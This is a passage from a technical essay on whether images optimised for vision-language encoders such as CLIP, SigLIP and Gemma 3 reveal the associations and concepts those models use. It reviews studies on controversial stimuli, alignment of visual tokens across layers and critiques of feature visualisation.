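Suppose a mower stands on grass in 80 per cent of the images made with the softmax encoder trained on LAION-400M. If changing only the loss to sigmoid lowers the figure to 78 per cent, while changing only the training data to LAION-2B lowers it to 55 per cent, the data matter more than the loss for this association. A fourth encoder, trained on LAION-2B with the sigmoid loss, would show whether the effect of the data depends on the loss.

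### Comparing features and reconstructions

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and Apple's AIMv2 without optimising any images. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of directions and describe each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them. In all four encoders, most of the heavily used directions were active almost only for images or almost only for texts.

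This similarity does not show that the encoders share particular features, because the team trained a separate dictionary for each. A rare feature may also be missing from SigLIP's dictionary simply because that training run did not find it. When the team trained dictionaries of 4,096 directions on the same encoder with different random seeds, matched directions had an average similarity of only 0.16, compared with 0.92 for the 512 most heavily used directions, which carried 99 per cent of the total weight. A better test for a shared feature would be to run the same photographs through both encoders and check whether the two directions are active for the same photographs.

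In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained networks to rebuild photographs from the patch features of frozen encoders. Reconstructions from SigLIP 2 were closer to the originals than those from SigLIP at all four resolutions they tried, whether they measured similarity with CLIP or SigLIP 2. They attribute this to SigLIP 2's additional training tasks, several of which require information about image detail. The training data also differed. SigLIP was trained on the English part of a collection, and SigLIP 2 on a multilingual part of it.

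Higher resolution improved the reconstructions too. Images optimised with SigLIP 2, or with a high-resolution encoder, might therefore contain more detail without reflecting any new association. The reconstruction results may not apply here, though, because token optimisation uses one embedding of the whole image, while the reconstruction networks used the features of every patch.

### Guiding with several encoders at once

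A program can also add up the scores of several encoders and optimise one image for all of them. Fort and Whitaker did this with three ViT-B/32 models, one from OpenAI and two from OpenCLIP with different training data. They describe the improvement as marginal, but D'Orazio and colleagues later measured a considerable improvement.

Using several encoders gives better images, but those images are less useful for studying any one encoder. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose each element of a picture adds a fixed amount to an encoder's rescaled score.

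| Element | A | B | C | Average | B minus A | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mower | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Faint texture | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

When C guides the search alone, the texture raises the score more than the mower does. When all three encoders guide it, the texture adds only a third as much to the average score, while the mower adds as much as before, so the optimiser is more likely to draw a mower. But averaging also removes the dog, because including it now lowers the score, even though B associates dogs with mowers. Averaging therefore doesn't distinguish an association peculiar to one encoder from an adversarial pattern.

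The program needs to rescale the raw scores before adding them. If it adds a SigLIP logit to two CLIP cosines, the SigLIP logit will dominate the gradient because its values are much larger. Checking the result takes a fourth encoder, one that didn't steer the image.

### Images that make two encoders disagree

The last two columns of the table suggest finding differences more directly, by optimising the difference between two encoders' scores. Elements that both encoders score equally then have no effect on the search.

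Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed this idea to compare image classifiers as models of human vision. A controversial stimulus is an image that two models classify differently. For models $A$ and $B$ and categories such as 3 and 7, they maximised

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(3|x),\ 1-p_A(7|x),\ p_B(7|x),\ 1-p_B(3|x)\,\}$$

where $p_A(3|x)$ is the probability, according to $A$, that image $x$ contains a 3. The minimum is high only if $A$ detects a 3 and no 7 while $B$ detects a 7 and no 3. At least one of the models must then disagree with a human observer. An ordinary test image is much less informative, because good models mostly classify it the same way.

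Golan and colleagues first calibrated each model by rescaling its outputs with a slope and an intercept, chosen to make its probabilities as accurate as possible on test images. Without this step, an overconfident model could appear to disagree with the others more strongly than it does. CLIP-style encoders would need a similar step.

The study compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits and asked 30 people to judge 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. The model that best predicted people's judgements had learned what images of each digit look like, not only how to tell the digits apart. Many images made from pairs of ordinary classifiers looked meaningless to people, so both models were responding to adversarial patterns. The same would probably happen with two CLIP-style encoders if the program changed pixels freely. In the example, maximising C minus A would produce the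 faint texture.

A generator reduces this danger. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used a diffusion model to keep controversial digits looking natural. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) used two face generators to compare six networks with the same architecture but different training tasks and data. In that study, 864 people judged how different the faces in each pair looked. With random front-facing faces from the simpler generator, no network predicted these judgements significantly better than another. With controversial faces from the same generator, four networks clearly outperformed the other two. Encoders that agree on ordinary images may therefore still differ in important ways.

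Maximising a difference may also make the subject disappear. The mower contributes nothing to B minus A, so the best image might show only a dog. Maximum differentiation competition, an older method that Golan and colleagues discuss, avoids this by raising one model's score while keeping the other's constant. Here, one would raise B's score for "a lawn mower" while keeping A's at the level of a typical mower photograph. The result should still contain a mower, along with whatever B scores higher than A does. The image would not show how C responds, because it is made using only A and B.

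Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein applied a similar idea to a CLIP model in *DiG-IN* (2023). They optimised the inputs of a frozen Stable Diffusion model to maximise the difference between the probabilities that two classifiers assigned to the same category. One was a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which chose the category name most similar to the image. The other was a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels.

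The images showed several mistakes that the CLIP model made and the ConvNeXt did not. CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the optimised image had those words in front of a starry background. These mistakes fit the encoder treating a phrase as a bag of words, since each image matches parts of the category's name.

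The prompt for Stable Diffusion began with the category's name, so some of this content could have come from the generator rather than the CLIP model. Augustin and colleagues therefore searched LAION-5B, a larger public collection, for real pictures of similar scenes, and the CLIP model made the same mistakes on them.

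## From the encoder to a full vision-language model

The CLIP model that classified waffles as "waffle iron" only compares images with texts. Many chat models that answer questions about photographs contain the image half of such an encoder, and premise 5 is that the encoder's associations carry over to them. Whether they do depends on how much of the encoder the developers keep and what they connect it to.

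### What a chat model keeps of the encoder

Most of these chat models have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, often a single matrix or a small network, converts these vectors into the format that a language model takes as input. The results are called visual tokens, and they have nothing to do with a generator's latent tokens. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the user's text and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write its input as

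$$\big[\,P(v_1),\dots,P(v_n),\ e_1,\dots,e_m\,\big]$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of patch $i$, $P$ is the projector, and $e_j$ is the vector of text token $j$.

Google's Gemma 3 is a typical example. Its vision encoder is a SigLIP image network with about 400 million weights, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The encoder divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 averages neighbouring patches into a 16 × 16 grid and passes the resulting 256 visual tokens through a linear projector. The language model in the version with 4 billion weights has 34 layers.

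SigLIP's text network is missing from this design. The language model processes the words instead, and it learned most of what it associates with "a lawn mower" from text. To connect the parts, developers train the model to predict each token $y_k$ of a caption or answer from the image and the tokens before it:

$$L=-\sum_k\log \Pr(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1},\ \text{image})$$

SigLIP's loss requires a phrase and a fitting image to have similar vectors, but the chat model's loss does not. An image optimised for SigLIP's text embedding of "a lawn mower" shows an association between SigLIP's text encoder and its image encoder, and the chat model contains only the image encoder.

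The chat model also uses the image encoder differently. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) points out that CLIP computes its score from one vector for the whole image, while chat models built on the same encoder receive the vectors of all 576 patches. A chat model may therefore respond to details that hardly affect the CLIP score.

The encoder's weights may have changed too. Google fine-tuned Gemma 3's encoder on data from visual assistant tasks and then froze it. The developers of InternVL 3, another open chat model, trained its encoder jointly with the rest of the model, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). Some recent models have no such encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes how the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 feeds patches of pixels straight into the language model. The other versions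 have separate encoders of 150 or 550 million weights, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

### Optimising an image for a word inside Gemma 3

Optimising an image for the language model's own representation of a phrase avoids the need for SigLIP's text encoder. Jain and Stergiou (2025), in *MIMIC*, turned the internal vectors of a vision-language model into images. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, did so for individual words at chosen layers of Gemma 3, which is the closest existing test of premise 5. They optimise pixels directly, without a generator.

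The target is a concept vector from the language model. To obtain one for "Jupiter", the program passes the word to Gemma 3 as if a user had typed it, stops at layer $\ell$, and averages the vectors at the word's token positions. Call this average $a_\ell(p)$. To remove the large component that all words share, the program subtracts the average over 100 other words $w_j$, such as "gondola" and "knowledge":

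$$r_\ell(p)=a_\ell(p)-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}a_\ell(w_j)$$

The image $x$ passes through the encoder, the projector and the first $\ell$ layers of the language model, which gives a vector $h_i$ for each visual token. The program centres these vectors by subtracting $\bar h$, the average for a plain grey image, and combines them in a weighted sum:

$$r_\ell(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(h_i-\bar h),\qquad \alpha_i\propto\exp\frac{s_i+\log g_i}{\tau}$$

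Here $s_i$ is the cosine between the centred vector of patch $i$ and the concept vector, so patches that already resemble the concept get more weight. The factor $g_i$ gives extra weight to patches near the centre of the picture, strongly at first and less as the run continues. This encourages one central object instead of scattered fragments.

The temperature $\tau$ determines how selective the sum is. If two patches are equally far from the centre and have cosines of 0.3 and 0.2, the first gets only 1.2 times the weight of the second at layers 10 to 25, where $\tau$ is 0.5. At layers 1, 5 and 30, where $\tau$ is 0.005, it gets nearly 500 million times the weight. In those layers, the image's vector is practically that of its best-matching patch.

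The program then maximises the cosine between $r_\ell(x)$ and $r_\ell(p)$ using Direct Ascent Synthesis, which builds the image from layers at many resolutions. It starts from a grey 448 × 448 pixel image and takes 600 steps, with random shifts and noise at each step.

This scoring is better suited to showing an object than its surroundings. If one patch showing the mower supplies nearly all of the score at layer 1, adding grass elsewhere in the picture barely changes the score, except where the encoder has mixed information between patches. VQGAN-CLIP's small crops have the opposite effect.

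### What GPT-5 recognised

Wybitul and colleagues made images at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They report over 100 concepts in 13 categories, although their list contains 105 concepts in 14 categories. To judge the images, they asked GPT-5, which took no part in the optimisation, what each one showed. One version of the question gave no hint, and the other named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?" They collected ten answers to each version for every image, and a smaller model checked whether each answer named the concept.

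With the hint, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals at layer 1, about 70 per cent of the seasons, half of the activities and 30 per cent of the celebrations. The recognition rate reached about 25 per cent in the early layers for cities, objects, sports and school subjects. It stayed near zero at every layer for famous people, nationalities and tasks for language models, such as "translating".

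The result for seasons is less impressive than it looks, because the category contains only four concepts and random guessing among them would be right 25 per cent of the time. Animals provide much better evidence. GPT-5 recognised about 45 per cent of them at layers 1 and 5 even without the hint, when it could have named anything. But this category is also small, and ten answers about one image are not ten independent tests. If GPT-5 recognises five of ten animals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 24 to 76 per cent.

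Most other categories needed the hint. Without it, GPT-5 recognised 25 to 40 per cent of the objects in the first ten layers and some of the cities and activities, but almost nothing in the remaining categories. Wybitul and colleagues suggest that the right content is present but not clear enough to identify without context. The rates are also noisy. A hint should not make recognition harder, but in the late layers GPT-5 recognised 35 to 40 per cent of the animals without it and only about 25 per cent with it.

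As with CLIP, many optimised images from layer 1 onwards contain writing that names or describes the concept, and some successes consist of such writing instead of a picture. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these images, but they found that successes for objects and cities without the hint often involved text.

People would find many of the images that GPT-5 recognised hard to identify. The images are not simply adversarial, since a second network identified the subject, but a person looking for associations in them might see very little. Wybitul and colleagues consider recognition by GPT-5 sufficient for testing whether text and image vectors align, but think a tool that explains models must also produce images that people can recognise.

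A failed run does not prove that an association is absent, because the optimiser may have missed a suitable image. Gemma 3 may well connect "Einstein" with a face that this method cannot draw. The recognition rates are therefore lower limits on the share of concepts that align.

### The collapse in the middle layers

Recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma 3, to near zero for animals, and recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30. A separate experiment by Wybitul and colleagues suggests why. They used cosine similarity to compare the concept vectors for "apple" and "orange" with the plain patch averages of 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In the early and late layers, each vector was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. Between about layers 15 and 22, both vectors were closer to white noise than to any of the photographs,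 so maximising the similarity at these layers is unlikely to steer the generator towards fruit.

The information is still present in those layers. When Wybitul and colleagues used only the best-matching patch of each photograph, the right fruit still scored higher, though by a smaller margin. The collapse therefore seems to come from how the method combines patches. To test their weighting, they replaced it with a plain average, and the collapse remained. But with $\tau=0.5$, the weighted sum at layers 15 and 20 hardly favors patches that match the concept, so it was already close to a plain average. A lower temperature in those layers would be a better test.

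InternVL 3 8B showed no collapse. Its optimised images of animals, the only category the team tried, remained recognisable in the middle layers, and its cosine similarities separated apples from oranges throughout. InternVL's developers trained the encoder jointly with the language model, while Gemma's encoder stayed frozen, but nobody has tested whether this difference explains the results.

### The case for late alignment

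Earlier studies concluded that text and images align only in the middle and late layers of the language model. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to visual tokens in LLaVA 1.5, a chat model built on CLIP. The logit lens passes an intermediate vector through the model's output layer to see which word it would predict. Across 170 photographs with a large object, the best layer for each photograph was on average 25.7 of 33, and at that layer 23.7 per cent of the object's patches decoded to its name. Qwen2-VL showed a similar pattern, with some correct words even in early layers. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives an example from LLaVA in which the patches of a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards.

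The logit lens is biased towards late layers, because the output layer was trained on vectors from the end of the network. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided this problem by using sparse autoencoders, each trained on text alone to find a dictionary of directions in one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They connected a CLIP image network to Gemma and trained only a linear projector between the two. This left Gemma unchanged, so the dictionaries remained valid.

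They then measured how accurately the dictionaries could reconstruct the visual tokens, how many directions this took, and whether the descriptions of the most active directions fitted the image. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the visual tokens looked unlike anything the language model produces from text. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) also finds that visual tokens move towards the region of text vectors through the layers.

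### Different measures of alignment

Both results can be true. Suppose the second coordinate of a vector distinguishes apples from oranges, and the first is 5 for every image and 0 for every text. The word "apple" has the vector $(0, 1)$ and a photograph of an apple has $(5,\ 0.5)$. Their cosine is about 0.1. An autoencoder trained only on text will reconstruct the photograph's vector badly, because the first coordinate was always 0 in its training data. But subtracting the average image vector, $(5, 0)$, leaves $(0,\ 0.5)$, which points in the same direction as the word's vector. Venhoff and colleagues measured whether the whole vector resembles text, while Wybitul and colleagues first removed the constant part, which is one form of the modality gap.

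Krojer and colleagues provide evidence for another difference. They compared visual tokens with vectors from several layers of the language model for words in about 3 million captions. They then used GPT-5 to check whether any of the five closest words fitted the patch or something elsewhere in the image. On average across 15 models and all layers, 68 per cent of visual tokens passed this fairly lenient test, compared with 24 per cent for the logit lens. Even before the first layer, the visual tokens were mostly closest to text vectors from the middle of the network, such as layer 8 or 16. A method that compares them only with text from the same early layer will therefore match them poorly, even though their meaning is already readable.

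Results from Llama models show how much the apparent alignment between visual tokens and text depends on the measure. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the analysis by Venhoff and colleagues and confirmed late alignment in two Gemma 2 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that visual tokens did not come to resemble text at any layer. But Krojer and colleagues could interpret most visual tokens at every layer of the closely related Llama 3 8B.

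| Study | What visual tokens are compared with | Language model | Where they align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Words at the output layer | LLaVA 1.5 | Best around layer 26 of 33 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Text dictionary of the same layer | Gemma 2 2B | From about layer 18 of 26 |
| Kravets and colleagues | Text dictionary of the same layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Nowhere |
| Krojer and colleagues | Words in captions, from several layers | Llama 3 8B and others | All layers |
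| Wybitul and colleagues | One word at the same layer, after centring | Gemma 3 4B | Early layers, partly in late ones |

"Layer 1" refers to the first layer of the language model. By then the image has already passed through all of SigLIP, which learned from captioned images, and through a projector trained to suit the language model. Alignment at this layer is therefore less surprising than it would be at the first layer of the encoder.

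The remaining disagreement is whether the language model uses the early alignment at all. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, tested this in LLaVA-NeXT by adding vectors to its visual tokens. When they added the difference between the average vectors of two kinds of photographs, the model's description changed accordingly. For instance, after they added the vector for pizza, the model described hay bales on a farm as a picnic. A difference computed from the names of the two categories worked no better than a random vector.

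This is the strongest evidence against treating text and image vectors as interchangeable, although it comes from a different model. It is compatible with the optimised images, because to draw an octopus the optimiser only needs the cosine to rise a little as the picture becomes more like one. A text vector that points only slightly in the right direction may be enough for that but too inaccurate to change the model's answer.

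Late alignment may not matter much for the answer either. Rajaram and colleagues found that deleting all the visual tokens after layer 12 hardly affected how coherent the descriptions were. Coherence is a weak test, since a fluent description can be wrong. Neo and colleagues tested whether answers were correct, and found that LLaVA 1.5 still took information from the object's patches in the middle to late layers. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) reports that copying visual tokens from later layers back into early ones closed 32 per cent of the performance gap between image and text versions of the same tasks. The early tokens are therefore readable, but models would perform better if they had the later versions sooner.

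For premise 5, the optimised images show that Gemma 3's vector for a word can produce a recognisable picture of the thing the word names. This is depiction, not association, by the definition used for grass and lawn mowers. Wybitul and colleagues did not count unrequested details, and they made no matching images with SigLIP's text network. A direct test would optimise images for the same phrases using Gemma's concept vector and SigLIP's text embedding as separate targets, then check whether a detail such as grass appears equally often with each. The test would need a scoring rule that gives the background more weight than Wybitul and colleagues' rule does at layer 1.

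### Videos of what a model distinguishes

Other researchers have tried to visualise a chat model's answers instead of its internal vectors. Stergiou's *TRANSPORTER* (CVPR 2026) makes videos of the difference between two possible descriptions, such as "walk" and "run". It uses a frozen, pretrained text-to-video generator, Wan2.2. A separately trained network converts the generator's internal representation of a video into the form the vision-language model normally receives from its encoder, so that the model can describe the video.

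For each pair of descriptions, the program learns a vector $q$ that changes the generator's prompt from one to the other. Let $c$ and $c'$ be the two encoded prompts, and let $G(c)$ be the generator's prediction of how to turn the current noise into a video. The program minimises

$$\big\lVert\,G(c)+\lambda\,\Delta v-G(c+\lambda q)\,\big\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta v=G(c')-G(c)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Hellinger distance between the vision-language model's word probabilities for the two videos. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the model gives "walk" and "run" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one video and the reverse for the other, $\lambda$ is about 0.63. After training, the user can set $\lambda$ by hand to produce a gradual change from walking to running.

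Stergiou tested three vision-language models, including the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3. For VideoLLaMA 3, the videos had an average CLIP score of 35.4, compared with 16.7 for the best method that optimises the input directly, and they looked much more like real videos. These gains mainly reflect the quality of Wan2.2's video generation, since the other method has no video generator. A more relevant test compared the model's own descriptions of the videos with the intended descriptions. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.11 to 0.26, which is still low.

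In the formula as written, the vision-language model contributes only the size of the change. The direction $\Delta v$ is the difference between the generator's responses to the two prompts, so Wan2.2, the generator, determines what running looks like. In one example with Phi 4 MM, the number of peppers on a chopping board changed across much of the range of $\lambda$, while the thickness of the slices changed only in part of it. Stergiou takes this as a sign of what the vision-language model has learned, but the generator could produce the same pattern by itself. Training the vectors with a constant $\lambda$ would help show how much the vision-language model adds.

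The researcher also has to choose both descriptions in advance, so TRANSPORTER is unlikely to reveal an association that nobody thought to look for.

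## Whether the images reveal concepts the encoder uses

Premise 6 is about photographs somebody took, and token optimisation produces a different kind of image. If the optimised image for "a nurse" shows a woman in a hospital corridor, that image is direct evidence for only one of the several things we could mean by the encoder's "concept" of a nurse.

### Three meanings of "internal concept"

A concept can be a region of the embedding space, such as all embeddings whose cosine similarity with the embedding of "a nurse" exceeds a certain value. The optimised image's embedding is one point in that region, usually an extreme one, so the image shows something the region contains but is weak evidence of where most photographs of nurses lie.

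A concept can also be a feature inside the network. Each layer computes a list of numbers from an image $x$, its activations $h(x)$. A feature is a direction $d$ in the space of these activations for which $d\cdot h(x)$ is large when the image contains a particular thing, such as a uniform, and small otherwise. An optimised image may activate such a feature, but the procedure does not identify the feature.

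In the most demanding sense, a concept is something that affects the encoder's output on ordinary photographs. Let $s(x)$ be a photograph's score for the phrase, and $s_{-f}(x)$ its score after someone has set feature $f$ to zero inside the network. The average effect of the feature is

$$E(f)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\text{photographs}}\big(s(x)-s_{-f}(x)\big)$$

A network can represent something without using it. Chew and colleagues found that some image networks held information about off-centre objects, but this information never reached the final embedding. Premise 6 requires an effect on the output. Scoring matched photographs with and without a detail can show that the detail affects the output, and $E$ can show which part of the network is responsible.

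### Many routes to the same score

Token optimisation controls only one number, the cosine. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the cosine depends on an embedding of 512 numbers, while each earlier layer holds 50 vectors of 768 numbers, or 38,400 in total. Very different activations in those layers can therefore produce the same cosine.

A small network shows how this affects the interpretation of an image. Let $u$ measure how clearly an image shows a uniform, and let $n$ measure the strength of a fine texture. In photographs, $n$ never exceeds 1. The network's score is the sum of two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(n-1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

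| Image | $u$ | $n$ | Uniform unit | Texture unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a nurse | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Texture only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Optimised image with a uniform | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The last image shows a recognisable uniform and scores higher than the photograph, but half of its score comes from a unit that no photograph activates.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues showed how different two images with nearly the same activations can look. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of a network. Then they started from noise and changed the pixels over 24,000 steps until the new image produced almost the same activations at that stage. The activations at all later stages also match, as does the final decision, but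 those at earlier stages can differ. Matching activations this closely is a much stricter requirement than high cosine similarity.

The team called these images model metamers and asked people to sort them into 16 categories such as "dog" and "chair". They tested ten standard vision networks, and each recognised its own metamers about as well as the original photographs. People's accuracy fell almost to chance (about 6 per cent) for metamers from the networks' last stages. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results.

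Feather and colleagues made the metamers by changing pixels without a generator, so the metamers are more like adversarial images than TiTok's output. They deliberately left out a preference for natural-looking images because it would hide differences between the network and people. By the same reasoning, a recognisable image is weaker evidence about the encoder if a generator helped to make it. Adding a preference for smooth images did make the metamers easier to recognise, but training the network adversarially, the approach behind CLIPAG, helped more.

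### How a network processes optimised images

The best-known criticism of synthesised images is *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), a study of feature visualisation, which optimises an image to activate a chosen unit. The researchers first built networks that make this method produce misleading images. In one, a modified version of the image classifier Inception-V1, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but visualising it produces a picture of a doughnut.

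The circuit contains a small classifier, $E$, that puts out 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With $F$ for the original feather unit, $D$ for the doughnut unit and $k$ for a large constant, the new unit $A$ in effect computes

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, $E=1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, $E=0$ and $A$ equals $D$. Installing such circuits throughout the last layer changed all of the layer's visualisations but lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

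Another manipulation needed no classifier because visualisations activate units much more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added components to a ResNet-50 that are inactive on photographs and respond only to extreme activations. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and accuracy did not change.

There is no reason to think that the developers of CLIP or SigLIP built in anything like this. The manipulations show only that a network's visualisations and its behaviour on photographs can come apart. To see whether this also happens in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified Inception-V1 processes photographs and visualisations of the same category. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images, and put the result on a common scale:

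$$r=\frac{\rho_{\text{visualisation}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of the same category, $\rho_{\text{different}}$ is the average for photographs of different categories, and $\rho_{\text{visualisation}}$ is the average between photographs of a category and its visualisation. In the first two thirds of the layers, $r$ was close to zero, so the activations for a picture made for "cat" were no more similar to those for a cat photograph than the activations for an aeroplane photograph would be. The similarity rose in the last third.

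They also proved that we can't, in general, predict how a network will respond to other images from the images with the highest and lowest activation. Consider $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=x^{10}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Both have a minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x=1$. But at $x=0.8$, $f$ is 0.8 and $g$ is about 0.11, so we can't even determine from the extremes which of them the value is closer to. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but the extremes may still be informative for the networks people actually train.

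The experiment on the unmodified network is the most serious objection to premise 6, but it covers only one classifier and one visualisation method, which used no generator. No one seems to have published the same test on token-optimised images. It would need a different baseline, because any image from TiTok's decoder produces early-layer activations similar to a photograph's. One could compare photographs of nurses with images optimised for "a nurse" and for "a mechanic". Well before the final embedding, the activations for the "nurse" images should be closer to those for the photographs than the activations for the "mechanic" images are.

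Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such visualisations to explore a network, and other methods to confirm what they suggest.

### Predicting a network's responses

If optimised images reveal what a network responds to, they should help people predict its responses to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with channels of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Ten people saw reference images for a channel and had to choose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised reference images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

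Another experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. With only one, accuracy was 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs. The task may favour photographs, because the reference and test photographs came from the same collection. Participants could match them by general appearance without working out which part the channel responds to.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether synthetic images help people judge which parts of an image affect a channel's activation. Nguyen and colleagues had argued that an image made from scratch can show whether the grass matters to a lawn-mower neuron, which a photograph cannot. In the new task, people saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a grey or similarly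 plain square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more.

The team recruited 323 people online. Accuracy was 67 per cent with synthetic reference images, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs and other alternatives, and 60 per cent with no reference images. The synthetic images helped a little, but there was no sign of the special advantage Nguyen and colleagues had expected.

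Both experiments concern channels inside a classifier, while token optimisation uses a phrase and the encoder's final output. An equivalent test would show people optimised images for "a nurse" and ask them which of two photographs CLIP scores higher for that phrase. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to assume that retrieved photographs would help people predict CLIP's scores at least as well as optimised images would.

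### Replies since 2025

Newer methods are designed to produce images that the network processes more like photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising activation. For each channel, it sorts both sets of activations and compares them in order, regardless of where they occur in the picture. If the values are 3, 1 and 2 for the new image and 6, 2 and 4 for the reference, it compares 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6.

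This addresses part of the criticism by constraining intermediate layers as well as the final score. People in a user study found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods. But the reference photographs bring back the problem of co-occurrence. Görgün and colleagues note that the photographs for a bird's beak unit may also show grass, and they reduce the problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Their method has no generator whose prior could influence the picture.

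Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept a generator but replaced the search for a maximum with sampling. Their target is the distribution

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images, approximated by a diffusion model, and $s$ is the activation of a feature. This has the same form as the simple model of a generator's prior and an encoder's preference. Of all distributions with a given average activation, it stays closest to $p$ by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

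Sampling matters because an optimiser moves towards the most probable point of a distribution, which can be very different from a typical sample. For example, the noise that FLUX-schnell receives consists of 65,536 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The most probable point is all zeros, which has a length of 0, but nearly all samples have a length close to 256.

Zhou and colleagues tested 100 random features of the image network DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images expressed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. Sampling averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for an optimisation method and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model through its text prompt. The ratings did not include retrieved photographs, so the study doesn't overturn the results of Borowski and colleagues. Some of the images'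 clarity may also come from the diffusion model, and the researchers acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

In another experiment, they guided the sampler with both a feature's activation and a CLIP score for a fixed prompt. Across four images, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the content changed considerably. This is only one feature and one prompt, but it shows that a text score can determine much of a picture while a feature's activation stays nearly constant.

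### What synthesis still offers

Retrieval can only return images that are in its collection. If every nurse in the collection wears a uniform, retrieval cannot show whether the encoder would score a nurse in ordinary clothes highly. The highest-scoring images can also be hard to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers often respond to only a few small patches, sometimes just one, so the whole image reveals little unless those patches are marked. Synthesis does not search a collection, though the generator's training data still affects the images it produces.

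Recognition by an independent model is also evidence of what an image shows. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to other networks. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly the ones people recognised. A held-out encoder is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human judge when there are thousands of images to check. It can establish that an image shows a nurse, but not that the guiding encoder processed the image as it would a photograph.

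*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) provides some evidence from a case where the answer is known. It applied the technique to a model that predicts brain activity, targeting the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Repeated runs consistently gave face-like images. The run with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so the paper recommends looking at several runs instead of picking the top score. It also warns that the images are more extreme than anything in nature.

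### Finding and removing features in CLIP

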